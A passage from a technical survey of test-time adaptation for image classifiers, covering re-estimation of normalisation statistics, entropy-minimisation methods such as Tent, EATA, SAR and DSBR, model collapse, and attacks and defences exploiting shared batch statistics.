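independent ones. With $r=0.1$, the 49 positions in the last layer are worth about 8, and the 12,544 in the first only about 10. This replaces $n$ by $nm$ in the formula for $w^*$, and for the shift of 0.2 it raises the best weight from 0.14 to 0.57. Pooling is what makes adaptation from a handful of images feasible in the first place. But it cannot make up for a lack of variety: four pictures of the same patch of grass are still pictures of one patch of grass.

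In the simple model, the best number of pseudo-samples is $N=s^2/D^2$, whatever the number of images $n$, so the weight on the target estimate should approach 1 as $n$ grows. Measurements on whole networks don't match this prediction. In Schneider and colleagues' results for 16, 32 and 64 images, the best $N$ among those they tried was always $2n$, which keeps the weight at one third. *SPeaR* (2026), which mixes statistics as one of its steps, had its lowest error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with equal weights, at every batch size tested from 4 to 256.

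One plausible reason is that the calculation minimises the error in one channel's mean, whereas the experiments measure classification error. The later layers learned their weights on source features, so mixing in some of the source statistics may help even when the target statistics are precise. The choice of $N$ also matters less with more images. With 64 images, Schneider and colleagues' scores varied by less than two points between $N=1$ and $N=128$.

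Some methods try to avoid a fixed weight. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) treats each recording session of muscle signals as a new domain. It lets the weight change as data accumulates, after finding that 7 or 14 repetitions of the gestures gave more representative statistics than fewer did. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) adapts to one scan at a time, so it has hardly any data for choosing a weight. It builds a set of models with evenly spaced weights between source and target statistics, and combines their predictions.

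### Shifts that new statistics do not correct

The formula for $w^*$ implies that replacing the statistics does harm when the domain has barely changed. ImageNet-V2 is close to that case, because its photographs were newly collected to resemble the original ImageNet test set. In Nado and colleagues' tests, replacing the statistics lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.0% to 58.3%.

Re-estimation generally reduced error less on natural shifts than on corruptions. Schneider and colleagues found that it cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. This required batches of more than 32 images and used no source statistics. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The angle and background differ from object to object,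 so the images share no displacement that a mean could capture. Re-estimation is better suited to camera-trap images, because the light and background recur from picture to picture.

A batch that mixes domains has the same problem. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found that with up to 19 types of corruption at once, the new statistics still gave better-calibrated probabilities than the stored ones, though the advantage was smaller than with a single type.

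Models trained on very large collections gain little or nothing from re-estimation. It lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6 to 56.7, but raised the error of a larger version, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that it also hurt a model trained with 300 million extra images. Their explanation is that such a collection already includes many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics describe the target better than a small batch can.

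### Single images and skewed batches

Full replacement fails when the batch is one image. Its error on CIFAR-100-C was 99.0%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Standardising an image by its own statistics gives each channel the same mean and variance whatever the image shows, which erases much of what distinguishes one image from another.

In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) propose AugBN, a method for single images. It makes several copies of the image, altered in ways that shouldn't change its label, and runs them through the network with the original. In each layer, the original gets half the weight in the target statistics and the copies share the other half. AugBN then mixes these statistics with the source's, using the entropy of the predictions to choose the mixing weight for each image. After the prediction, the network returns to its original state.

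The copies are a poor substitute for more photographs, as Khurana and colleagues acknowledge, because they all come from one picture. If the channel means of the original and ten copies all had correlations of 0.9 with one another, averaging them as AugBN does would reduce the variance by only 7%. Resetting after each image has the clear advantage that a stream of mixed domains does no damage. In Khurana and colleagues' comparison, mixing the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C lowered the accuracy of an online method with large batches from 81.2% to 67.6%.

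MixNorm also starts from single inputs. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), it predicts statistics for each one and refines them with a moving average over earlier inputs. It was a response to the common practice of testing with batches of 200, which few deployed systems can reliably collect.

A new domain also affects some layers and channels more than others, so a single weight for the whole network is a compromise. In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) learn a separate weight $\alpha$ for every channel of every layer before deployment, while the labelled source data are still available. They alter the training images to imitate a shift, and measure how much each channel's gradients for $\gamma$ and $\beta$ differ between the original and altered versions. Channels with larger differences start with larger weights on the target statistics. They then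 train the weights on altered, labelled source images, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values, and keep the rest of the network fixed.

TTN also mixes variances more carefully:

$$\tilde\sigma^2=\alpha\sigma_t^2+(1-\alpha)\sigma_s^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$$

The last term is the extra spread from pooling two groups with different means. If both groups have a variance of 1, their means are 2 apart and $\alpha=0.5$, the pooled variance is 2, whereas Schneider and colleagues' formula gives 1.

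Lim and colleagues compared the approaches on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity. The figures are error rates in per cent:

| Method | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Full replacement | 39.3 | 44.0 | 59.1 | 99.0 |
| Schneider and colleagues' mix | 36.6 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| TTN | 35.6 | 36.7 | 41.1 | 57.7 |

TTN is the best method with 16 images, but it leads Schneider and colleagues' much simpler mix by only 1.5 points, and with one image it is worse than no adaptation. TTN's weights stay the same for any batch size, whereas the mix puts less weight on the target as the batch shrinks. For a support set of a dozen or more, TTN's extra training phase gives a modest improvement, but the developer has to plan for it in advance.

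None of this helps if the images are unrepresentative. The mean of a burst of pictures of one agouti reflects the agouti as well as the site, and a network cannot separate the two, just as it cannot separate a shift from a change of class mix. *NOTE* (2022) addresses such batches in a stream, and points out that normalising them removes the content their images share, when the aim was to remove only the style. The method corrects the normalisation for individual inputs. It also keeps a memory of past inputs, balanced over time and over predicted classes, and adapts from that memory.

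The memory has to balance samples by predicted class because there are no labels, so it will balance them incorrectly if the model confuses two species. It also needs a stream long enough for other classes to appear. A balanced memory doesn't help someone who adapts once, on a dozen pictures from a single afternoon. Collecting the dozen on different days and at different hours would help more.

### Networks that store no statistics

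Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics from each input separately, so a small or skewed batch cannot distort them. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, tested what this is worth by running Tent on three networks. Tent re-estimates the statistics where there are any, and also updates the affine parameters to make predictions more confident. The figures are accuracies in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

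| Network | Unadapted | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 |

With batch normalisation, Tent ruined the classifier under both conditions. The transformer gained more than 17 points. The group-normalised network lost accuracy on average, but not on every type of corruption. With sorted images, its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated images and fell from 33.6% to 1.8% on foggy ones. Removing batch statistics therefore removes one cause of failure. The remaining failures come from pushing the model towards confident predictions, which can make it give every image the same label.

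The comparison doesn't isolate the normalisation layer, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in many other ways. Comparing the two ResNets is fairer, though they also started from very different accuracies. Niu and colleagues also ran test-time training, which updates a network on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. That method did work with batch normalisation and single images. They attribute this mainly to its use of a batch of many altered copies of each image, much as in AugBN.

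Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that whether developers should avoid batch normalisation depends on the deployment. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4, better than the 76.7 of unadapted batch normalisation but far behind the 62.2 of the adapted version. When the corruptions were shuffled together, group normalisation had the lower error, 57.3% against 60.9%. Batch normalisation is the better choice for a fixed camera with a steady shift and enough pictures to measure it, but a poor choice for inputs from many sources at once.

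Transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks in newer vision models, have no stored normalisation statistics to replace, but they still perform worse under domain shift. Layer normalisation subtracts the average over all the features of an input, so it removes a displacement only if every feature has moved by the same amount. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) found that corruptions move features by different amounts. In a vision transformer with 768 features in its final embedding, the feature that changed most was one of the same 50 or fewer for 80% of images, under every corruption. This suggested a displacement common to all the images of a domain.

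NEO removes it at the very end of the network. It averages the final embeddings of the target inputs and subtracts the result before the last layer:

$$\text{logits}=W\big(h(x)-\tilde\mu\big)+b,\qquad \tilde\mu=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(x_i)$$

There is no gradient step, and the network's weights don't change. The reason for subtracting the whole target mean, instead of its displacement from the source mean, comes from *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training. The embeddings of each class gather tightly around a class mean, and the class means spread out evenly around a common centre. Under idealised assumptions, including equally common classes, this centre is the origin, so the source mean is zero and the target mean equals the displacement. In a check with heavy Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean image and its noisy version was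 −0.44. Subtracting the true displacement raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the target mean, which requires no source data, raised it to 0.49.

On ImageNet-C, NEO improved a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, measured on the same 512 images per corruption that it used for adaptation. It didn't lower accuracy under any of the 15 corruptions. But nearly half of the average gain comes from reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain was 2.0 points over the other 14 corruptions and 0.7 points over the three kinds of noise among them. On ImageNet-R, the gain was 1.1 points.

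In the tests more relevant to few-shot use, Murphy and colleagues adapted on some images and measured accuracy on others. Adapting on one image raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and using more than 64 brought little further improvement. Adapting on 50 images of one class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points.

The geometry of neural collapse suggests that this last result does not solve the problem of skewed samples. Averaging images of class $k$ gives the displacement plus the class mean of $k$. Because the class means are evenly spread, subtracting that mean lowers the logit of $k$ and changes all the other logits by the same amount as each other. The ranking among the other 999 classes therefore stays the same, and only predictions of class $k$ suffer, which the test left out. If the ecologist's first dozen pictures were all empty, NEO could make the classifier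 less likely to label anything "empty", the most common answer in iWildCam. With only two classes, as in Camelyon17, the other class would gain whatever $k$ lost, and the decision boundary would move just as it did in the one-feature example.

### Hostile inputs

A conventional classifier processes each input independently. If a layer takes its mean from the batch, changing one image changes the standardised features of all the others, so someone who can submit images can influence predictions on other people's images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to study this.

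The attack assumes a powerful attacker who, like a malicious insider, knows the model's parameters, can read the other images in the batch and can add new ones. The attacker has no access to the training data and doesn't alter anyone else's images. Each batch contained 200 images from ImageNet-C at medium severity. With 10 hostile images in the batch, the attacker could make the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen image in 99.5% of trials when the model only re-estimated its statistics, and in at least 92.8% for five other methods that also updated parameters. Five hostile images were enough in 80.8% of trials against re-estimation alone. When the attacker aimed to raise the error across the whole batch, 20 hostile images increased it from 47.8% to 79.0% on the remaining images.

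Smaller images were harder to attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed 40 of the 200 places in the batch to succeed 92.8% of the time. A stealthier version of the attack, designed to limit the effect on the other images, reduced accuracy on them by about two percentage points and still succeeded in over 75% of trials.

Mixing in source statistics is a natural defence because it scales down a hostile contribution in the same proportion as sampling noise. Wu, Jia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on corrupted images with a weight of 0.6 on the source statistics. Using only source statistics in the last few layers strengthened the defence further. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of 20 hostile images against a standard model from 100% to about 50%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Starting from a model trained to resist adversarial images also helped, and adding the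 0.6 weight reduced the success rate to about 20%. An attacker with more images could still succeed. Against the resistant model with full replacement, 32 hostile images succeeded more than 70% of the time.

*MedBN* (2024) replaces the mean with the median, which extreme values can shift only slightly when there are few of them. If 10 of 200 values are arbitrarily large, the median moves only to about the 53rd percentile of the other 190. Tests of this defence mainly use an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method, the labels and the defence. This is the right standard because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

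Later studies changed the threat model. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), attackers and ordinary users query the same online model, and the study measures harm by the error on the ordinary users' separate inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) considers systems in which many clients personalise a shared model, each on its own unlabelled data. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) argues that earlier attacks were easy to notice because they damaged predictions in general or for a whole class. Its attack aims to cause errors only on inputs that carry a particular trigger and to leave other predictions looking normal, so monitoring overall accuracy or the mix of predicted classes would be unlikely to expose it.

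If the developer adapts the model once and then freezes the statistics, no later image can affect the prediction for another, so an attacker has to get a malicious image into the support set. A person can check 16 images before using them, although Wu, Jia and colleagues also succeeded with alterations that were almost invisible. One image in 16 is 6% of the sample, a larger share than the 10 in 200 that sufficed on ImageNet-C, and its effect on the statistics lasts for as long as the camera is in use.

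## Making predictions more confident, and why models collapse

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics leaves each layer's learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ unchanged. Entropy minimisation adjusts these as well, by training the network at deployment to make more confident predictions. Tent, introduced by Wang and colleagues, is the simplest such method, and many later methods modify it.

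### The Tent update

The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when $K$ classes share it equally. Tent's loss is the average entropy over a batch. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the images through the network, computing new normalisation statistics at each layer in turn.
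2. It outputs the predictions and averages their entropies.
3. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every normalisation layer, and leaves all other weights fixed.

The step comes after the prediction, so it affects only the next batch. A developer who adapts once has to take one or more steps before classifying anything, and then freeze the adapted model.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, derive the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit $\ell_k$ of class $k$:

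$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \ell_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+H)$$

A prediction of $p=(0.6,0.4)$ has an entropy of 0.673, and the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4 are −0.511 and −0.916. The entropy gradient is $-0.6\,(-0.511+0.673)=-0.097$ for the first logit and $-0.4\,(-0.916+0.673)=+0.097$ for the second, so a gradient descent step raises the first logit and lowers the second. Applying this step directly to the logits with a learning rate of 1 would change the probabilities to 0.646 and 0.354.

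Kang and Guo also prove that such a step raises the logit of the top class more than that of any less probable class, so changing one image's logits in this way would never change its predicted class. Tent can correct mistakes only because all the images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A step that makes the predictions for some images more confident also shifts the predictions for others, sometimes across a decision boundary.

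With two classes, the entropy gradient on each logit has magnitude $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the larger probability. It is zero at $p=0.5$, peaks at 0.22 when $p$ is about 0.82, and falls to 0.05 at $p=0.99$, so it is largest for predictions that are fairly but not completely confident.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. The confidence step contributed 3.0 of the 26.5 points gained on the first benchmark and 5.3 of the 29.9 on the second. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

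### When confidence is a good guide

Tent assumes that confident predictions tend to be right. Wang and colleagues found that this held on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. The assumption can fail when the unadapted model is poor. A classifier trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of photographed house numbers wrong, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. A method that trained on source and target data together reached 38.7%, so the shift could be at least partly overcome.

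The earlier one-feature example, with classes centred on −1 and +1 and a threshold at 0, makes the difference between success and failure easier to see. The correct log-odds for the upper class are $8x$. Suppose entropy minimisation can adjust only the offset, which amounts to moving the threshold. Inputs near the threshold have high entropy, so gradient descent moves the threshold towards wherever inputs are sparser. With unlimited data, the outcomes are these:

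| What happened at the new site | Share labelled "upper" before adapting | Final threshold | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input shifted by 0.8 | 67% | 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Every input shifted by 1.2 | 83% | falls without limit | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Class mix changed to 90/10 | 88% | −0.55 | 2.3% | 1.9% |

After a shift of 0.8, the lower class is centred on −0.2, just below the threshold, so the threshold moves up into the gap between the classes. After a shift of 1.2, the lower class is centred on 0.2, above the threshold. The nearest sparse region is now below the lower class, so the threshold moves down until the classifier labels everything "upper". The outcome changes at a shift of almost exactly 1, where half of the lower class has crossed the threshold and the classifier labels 75% of inputs "upper".

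Predicted labels alone are not enough to find that tipping point, because it depends on prediction bias, the gap between how often a model predicts a class and how often the class occurs. Measuring this bias requires the true class frequencies. In the third row, the classifier labels 88% of inputs "upper", and adaptation does no harm because 90% really are "upper".

Even in the two successful cases, a threshold far from all the data would give a lower entropy than the one gradient descent finds. Collapse, in which the model predicts one or a few classes whatever the input, is always among the best solutions to Tent's minimisation problem. Good results depend on gradient descent settling in a nearby local minimum before the model collapses.

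### Choosing which predictions to trust

One way to avoid reinforcing mistakes is to ignore uncertain predictions. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, tested this on ImageNet images with moderate Gaussian noise. They sorted the images by the entropy of the model's predictions, ran Tent on different fractions of them and measured accuracy on the whole set. The low-entropy images produced most of the gain in accuracy, and adding those with very high entropy reduced it.

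Their method, EATA, gives each image a weight of

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-H(x)} & \text{if } H(x)<E_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold $E_0$ to $0.4\log K$ in its tests of EATA. With two classes that is 0.277, so an image affects the update only if its top probability exceeds about 0.92, and the prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 above would have no influence. EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, because they would mostly repeat the same gradient.

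EATA's loss also includes the term $\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for the source domain, to keep the model accurate on familiar images. Computing the weights $\omega_i$ requires some images, and *RDumb* (2023) points out that EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet validation images, although the method is supposed to have no access to source data. On one of the benchmarks in *RDumb*, EATA with a vision transformer did worse than no adaptation.

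SAR, which Niu and colleagues describe in *Adapt in the Wild*, also filters by entropy, and changes how the model takes its steps. Liang and colleagues describe its objective as a minimax over entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there with a second forward and backward pass, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. It aims to reach a flat region, where one bad update changes the loss only a little.

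DeYO adds a second test of reliability because a wrong prediction can have low entropy. It scrambles the patches of an image and checks how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If it falls only a little, the prediction probably relied on colour or texture instead of the object's shape, and DeYO leaves the image out. This test seems less suited to tissue, which has no single object with a shape. Tim Nielen and colleagues report in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that DeYO raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, from 87.4% to 92.7% on the tissue dataset Camelyon17, but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on Histopantum, a set of tumour patches from four organs.

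With a single image there are no samples to select from, and minimising the entropy of its prediction just moves all the probability to the class that is already most likely. MEMO instead makes several altered copies of the image, averages their predictions and minimises the entropy of the average. For example, if two copies have predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. The loss is therefore low only if the predictions are confident and agree. A later method applies the same idea to text prompts. However, agreement among copies is weaker evidence than it appears, because fog that makes one copy look like a geyser is likely to do the same to the others.

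### Prediction bias turns into collapse

Nielen and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation. The model used group normalisation, which does not depend on batch statistics. They held back 20% of each target domain for the measurement.

| Target domain | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
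| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The results at the two hospitals follow the same pattern as the first two rows of the one-feature example. A bias of 13 points shrank almost to nothing, and one of 35 points grew until the model never predicted a tumour. Four cases are too few to show where the tipping point lies in a real network, but they do show that the bias was there before any adaptation.

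According to Nielen and colleagues, the bias arises when the features of one class drift towards those of another and partly cross the decision boundary, which stays fixed after training. At the hospital where the model collapsed, more than half of the tumour images had crossed over. They build on *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), in which Ori Press and co-authors describe how entropy minimisation pulls the features of images with the same predicted class into tighter clusters. This separates the classes more cleanly if the clusters match the true classes. But if most tumour images already lie in the "normal" cluster, it draws them further in, along with others near the boundary, so the next update starts from a larger bias. Press and co-authors identified a failure in which clusters drift away from their original centres during adaptation. Nielen and colleagues add that the domain shift can merge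 the clusters before adaptation starts.

Kang and Guo describe a similar process in CLIP-type models and prove a bound on it. Since no class has a larger probability than the top one, $\log p_k\le\log\max_j p_j$ for every $k$, and averaging over the classes gives $H(p)\ge-\log\max_j p_j$. Hence the top probability is at least $e^{-H(p)}$. If every image in a batch ranks the same class $k^*$ first, averaging over the images gives

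$$\bar p_{k^*}\ge e^{-L}$$

where $\bar p_{k^*}$ is that class's mean probability and $L$ is the average entropy. When $L$ is 0.5, the class has at least 61% of the probability. At 0.1 it has at least 90%, and at 0.01 at least 99%. In such a batch, lowering the loss is the same as approaching collapse.

The result about the top logit suggests that the shared ranking will persist as the entropy falls. However, the result applies only to steps taken directly on the logits, and a step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ may not necessarily move every image's logits in that direction. The bound also applies when $k^*$ is the right answer for every image.

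Corruption makes the shared ranking more likely because it makes CLIP's vectors for different images more alike. In Kang and Guo's tests, heavy Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images raised the average cosine similarity between two images' vectors from 0.79 to 0.92. When the vectors all point nearly the same way, the class whose text vector lies closest to that direction tends to rank first for every image. Tent collapsed in at least some conditions on six of the seven CLIP-type models Kang and Guo tested. Mean accuracy can rise despite such a collapse. On CLIP's standard vision transformer, Tent raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 62.0%, while accuracy under the three kinds of noise fell from 44.7% to 24.0%.

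### The dispute over the cause

Niu and colleagues attribute collapse to a few noisy samples with large gradients. In the runs that collapsed, the size of the gradient shot up and then fell rapidly. SAR's entropy filter is meant to exclude such samples, and its steps toward flat regions of the loss are meant to limit the damage from any that remain.

Nielen and colleagues tested this explanation. They computed the gradient each image produced on its own in the unadapted model, ranked the images by gradient size, and ran adaptation separately on subsets from different parts of the ranking. The results were nearly the same for every subset. Leaving out the large-gradient images did not prevent collapse in the domains where it had occurred, and using them did not cause it in domains that had adapted successfully. They conclude that large gradients are an effect of a collapse already under way.

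This is good evidence against the idea that a few identifiable bad images cause collapse. It isn't quite conclusive, because the ranking used gradients from the starting model. An image with a small gradient at first could produce a large one later and speed up the collapse.

Nielen and colleagues propose an explanation for the success of entropy filtering that does not depend on gradient size. Images near the decision boundary have the highest entropy, they suggest, and after two clusters merge, many of these images are on the wrong side. Ignoring them leaves a gap along the boundary, which helps the clusters separate again. We can't tell which explanation is right from the filter's success alone, because with two classes, a cut-off at a top probability of 0.92 removes both the images near the boundary and those around 0.82, which produce the largest gradients on the logits.

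The two sides disagree about gradients, but their findings overlap. *Adapt in the Wild* also reports that a measure of the features' bias towards particular classes grows faster early in adaptation when the shift is severe. Like Kang and Guo's results, this points to an imbalance between classes that entropy minimisation makes worse. An extension called SAR² penalises the bias, using a stored average feature for each class.

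### Rebalancing the classes

Nielen and colleagues' remedy, DSBR, changes the weight of each image in the loss:

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{H(p_i)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class of image $i$, and $\hat P$ is a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class. The estimate starts at $1/K$ for every class, and each batch normally contributes a tenth of the new value. If the model labels 85% of patches normal and 15% tumour, a patch labelled normal has a weight of $1/(2\times0.85)=0.59$ and one labelled tumour has a weight of 3.33, so the two groups have equal total weight.

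Across the pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, DSBR raised average balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%. Tent averaged 87.9%, with large gains on some pairs and a collapse to about 50% on others. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DSBR raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.4% to 49.7%, while Tent raised it to 32.2%.

Much of the gain on Camelyon17 seems to come from moving the decision boundary rather than from better features. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random tumour patch a higher tumour score than a random normal one, was already 97.0% without adaptation. DSBR raised it only to 98.8%, and Tent lowered it to 93.9%. Averaged over the four medical datasets, no method improved this measure by more than one point. Entropy minimisation makes wrong predictions more confident as well as right ones, so the scores become less useful for ranking patients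 by risk.

DSBR also relies on an assumption about the class mix. In the one-feature example with a shift of 1.2, its weights reverse the direction of the first step, and the threshold ends in the gap, with an error of 2.3% instead of 50%. With the 90/10 mix and no shift, the weights are wrong because the imbalance in the predictions is real. The threshold moves up into the common class and stops at about 0.7, where the error is roughly 25%, compared with 1.9% for Tent. Camelyon17 is balanced, so tests on it can't show this problem. Nielen and colleagues also tested DSBR on an artificially imbalanced ImageNet-C, where it raised a vision transformer's balanced accuracy by 14.2 points, so the failure isn't inevitable in networks with many classes.

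CAMA adds a term to the loss that acts on the average prediction $\bar p$ of the batch:

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi)$$

The second term measures how far $\bar p$ is from a reference class distribution $\pi$. Kang and Guo prove that if all predictions in a batch are identical and $\lambda>1$, the loss has a single minimum, which gives every class some probability. With $\lambda<1$, the minimum is a collapsed model. CAMA estimates $\pi$ before adapting, from the order in which each image ranks the classes, because the probabilities already contain the bias. On CIFAR-10-C, CAMA raised CLIP's accuracy from 61.2% to 79.5%. Using the average probabilities as $\pi$ instead gave 68.0%.

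Knowing the true class frequencies would have raised CAMA's score by only 0.1 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems that CAMA estimates those frequencies well, because it smooths $\pi$ so heavily that $\pi$ is always nearly flat. Under Kang and Guo's bound, with ten or more classes, the most favoured class in $\pi$ can exceed the least favoured by only about 17%. A nearly flat $\pi$ suits benchmarks with equally common classes, but on iWildCam, which has many empty pictures and rare species, the term would pull a correct set of predictions away from the truth.

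### Fixed targets and resets

OriTTA, a method by Hwang and colleagues, works out where the features of each class should lie from the trained classifier alone, without estimating anything about the classes from the target domain. The classifier's final layer has a weight vector for each class. Subtracting the average of these vectors from each one gives the direction in which that class's score rises fastest relative to the others. OriTTA also generates one synthetic image per class by adjusting random pixels until the model assigns the image to that class. These images help set a central point and a typical distance from it. The target for each class lies at that distance from the central point, along the class's direction.

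During adaptation, OriTTA updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to move a feature towards the target direction for its predicted class, but only if the feature is already fairly close to it. It stores one image per class and regularly pulls the features of these images back to their targets, so that the model doesn't drift while a class is absent. It also reclassifies the stored images from time to time. If it assigns more than a quarter of them to the same class, it restores the source weights.

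Hwang and colleagues compared it with earlier methods at a batch size of one, on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. The list includes ReCAP (2025) and SaTeen (2026), two recent attempts to improve on DeYO. The second and third columns give accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, in random order. Hwang and colleagues restored the source model before each of the 15 corruptions for the second column, but not for the third. The last column shows how many of 100 runs on fog fell below 5% accuracy.

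| Method | Restored each time | Not restored | Collapsed on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 | 100 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 | 0 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 12.7 | 0 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 12.5 | 66 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 13.9 | 33 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 | 10.8 | 62 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 | 0 |

DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen had better averages than EATA and SAR when the model was reset to its source version before each corruption, but they were much less reliable on fog. A single run of DeYO on fog could easily go well or badly. On a vision transformer the differences were small, with OriTTA at 65.6% and ReCAP at 65.0%. All of these tests used synthetic corruptions, so they don't show whether the targets also work when the camera or hospital changes.

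Resets are a cruder protection that works with any method. RDumb runs a version of EATA and returns to the source weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. In Hwang and colleagues' hardest test, with images sorted by class and no restoration between corruptions, EATA averaged 7.6% and RDumb averaged 28.6% with eleven resets. A fixed schedule also discards useful adaptation, so the timing of resets matters. SAR resets when entropy gets very low. In the same test, its reset was triggered about nine thousand times and restored a model that was already damaged, and SAR averaged 21.6%. Replacing SAR's reset with OriTTA's check on the stored images raised the average to 38.5%, with three resets.

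### What works with a dozen inputs

A batch size of one does not mean that a method needs little data. In these tests OriTTA adapted on 10,000 or 50,000 images per corruption. Several of the remedies depend on quantities that build up over a stream:

| Method | What it needs from the stream |
|---|---|
| CAMA | At least as many images as classes to estimate $\pi$, before any adaptation |
| DSBR | One batch of four or more with two classes; a running average over many batches with 1,000 classes |
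| OriTTA | 20 suitable features per class before its distance filter starts; 30 images between realignments and 200 between collapse checks |
| RDumb | 64,000 images before the first reset |

With a dozen pictures from a new camera, RDumb is equivalent to EATA. OriTTA can't use its realignment or its collapse check, but its fixed targets remain usable because they come from the source model. CAMA would need 182 images for iWildCam. On Camelyon17, a dozen patches are enough to compute DSBR's weights, but the resulting improvement may take much longer. On ImageNet-C fog, DSBR took about 400 batches of 64 images to remove the bias.

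The filters in EATA, SAR and DeYO work on any number of images, but they discard part of an already small sample. MEMO suits scarce data best because it needs only one image, although it learns only what that image shows about the site.

Tent can take a step on 12 images, but the step may well go the wrong way. In the one-feature example with a shift of 0.8, unlimited data leads to the right threshold, but the first step moves the threshold in the wrong direction about 35% of the time with 12 random inputs and about 20% of the time with 64. A single step at Tent's usual learning rate would change little either way, since Tent normally takes hundreds of steps.

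Repeating the step on the same few pictures increases its effect, good or bad. Suppose all twelve show empty grass and the classifier correctly ranks "empty" first for each. The bound then applies to the whole support set, and every further reduction in entropy pushes the mean probability of "empty" closer to 1. The predictions on those twelve pictures stay correct, so the ecologist cannot tell from them that the changes to the shared parameters may also be making the classifier more likely to predict "empty" for the next picture with an agouti in it.

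## Training a model in advance to adapt

Re-estimation and entropy minimisation apply a fixed rule to a model trained without it. A developer who has labelled data from many source domains can instead train the model to adapt before deployment. The developer treats one source domain as new, adapts the model to a few of its images without using their labels, and then uses the labels to measure how well the adapted model works. Repeating this thousands of times trains the model and the adaptation rule to work together.

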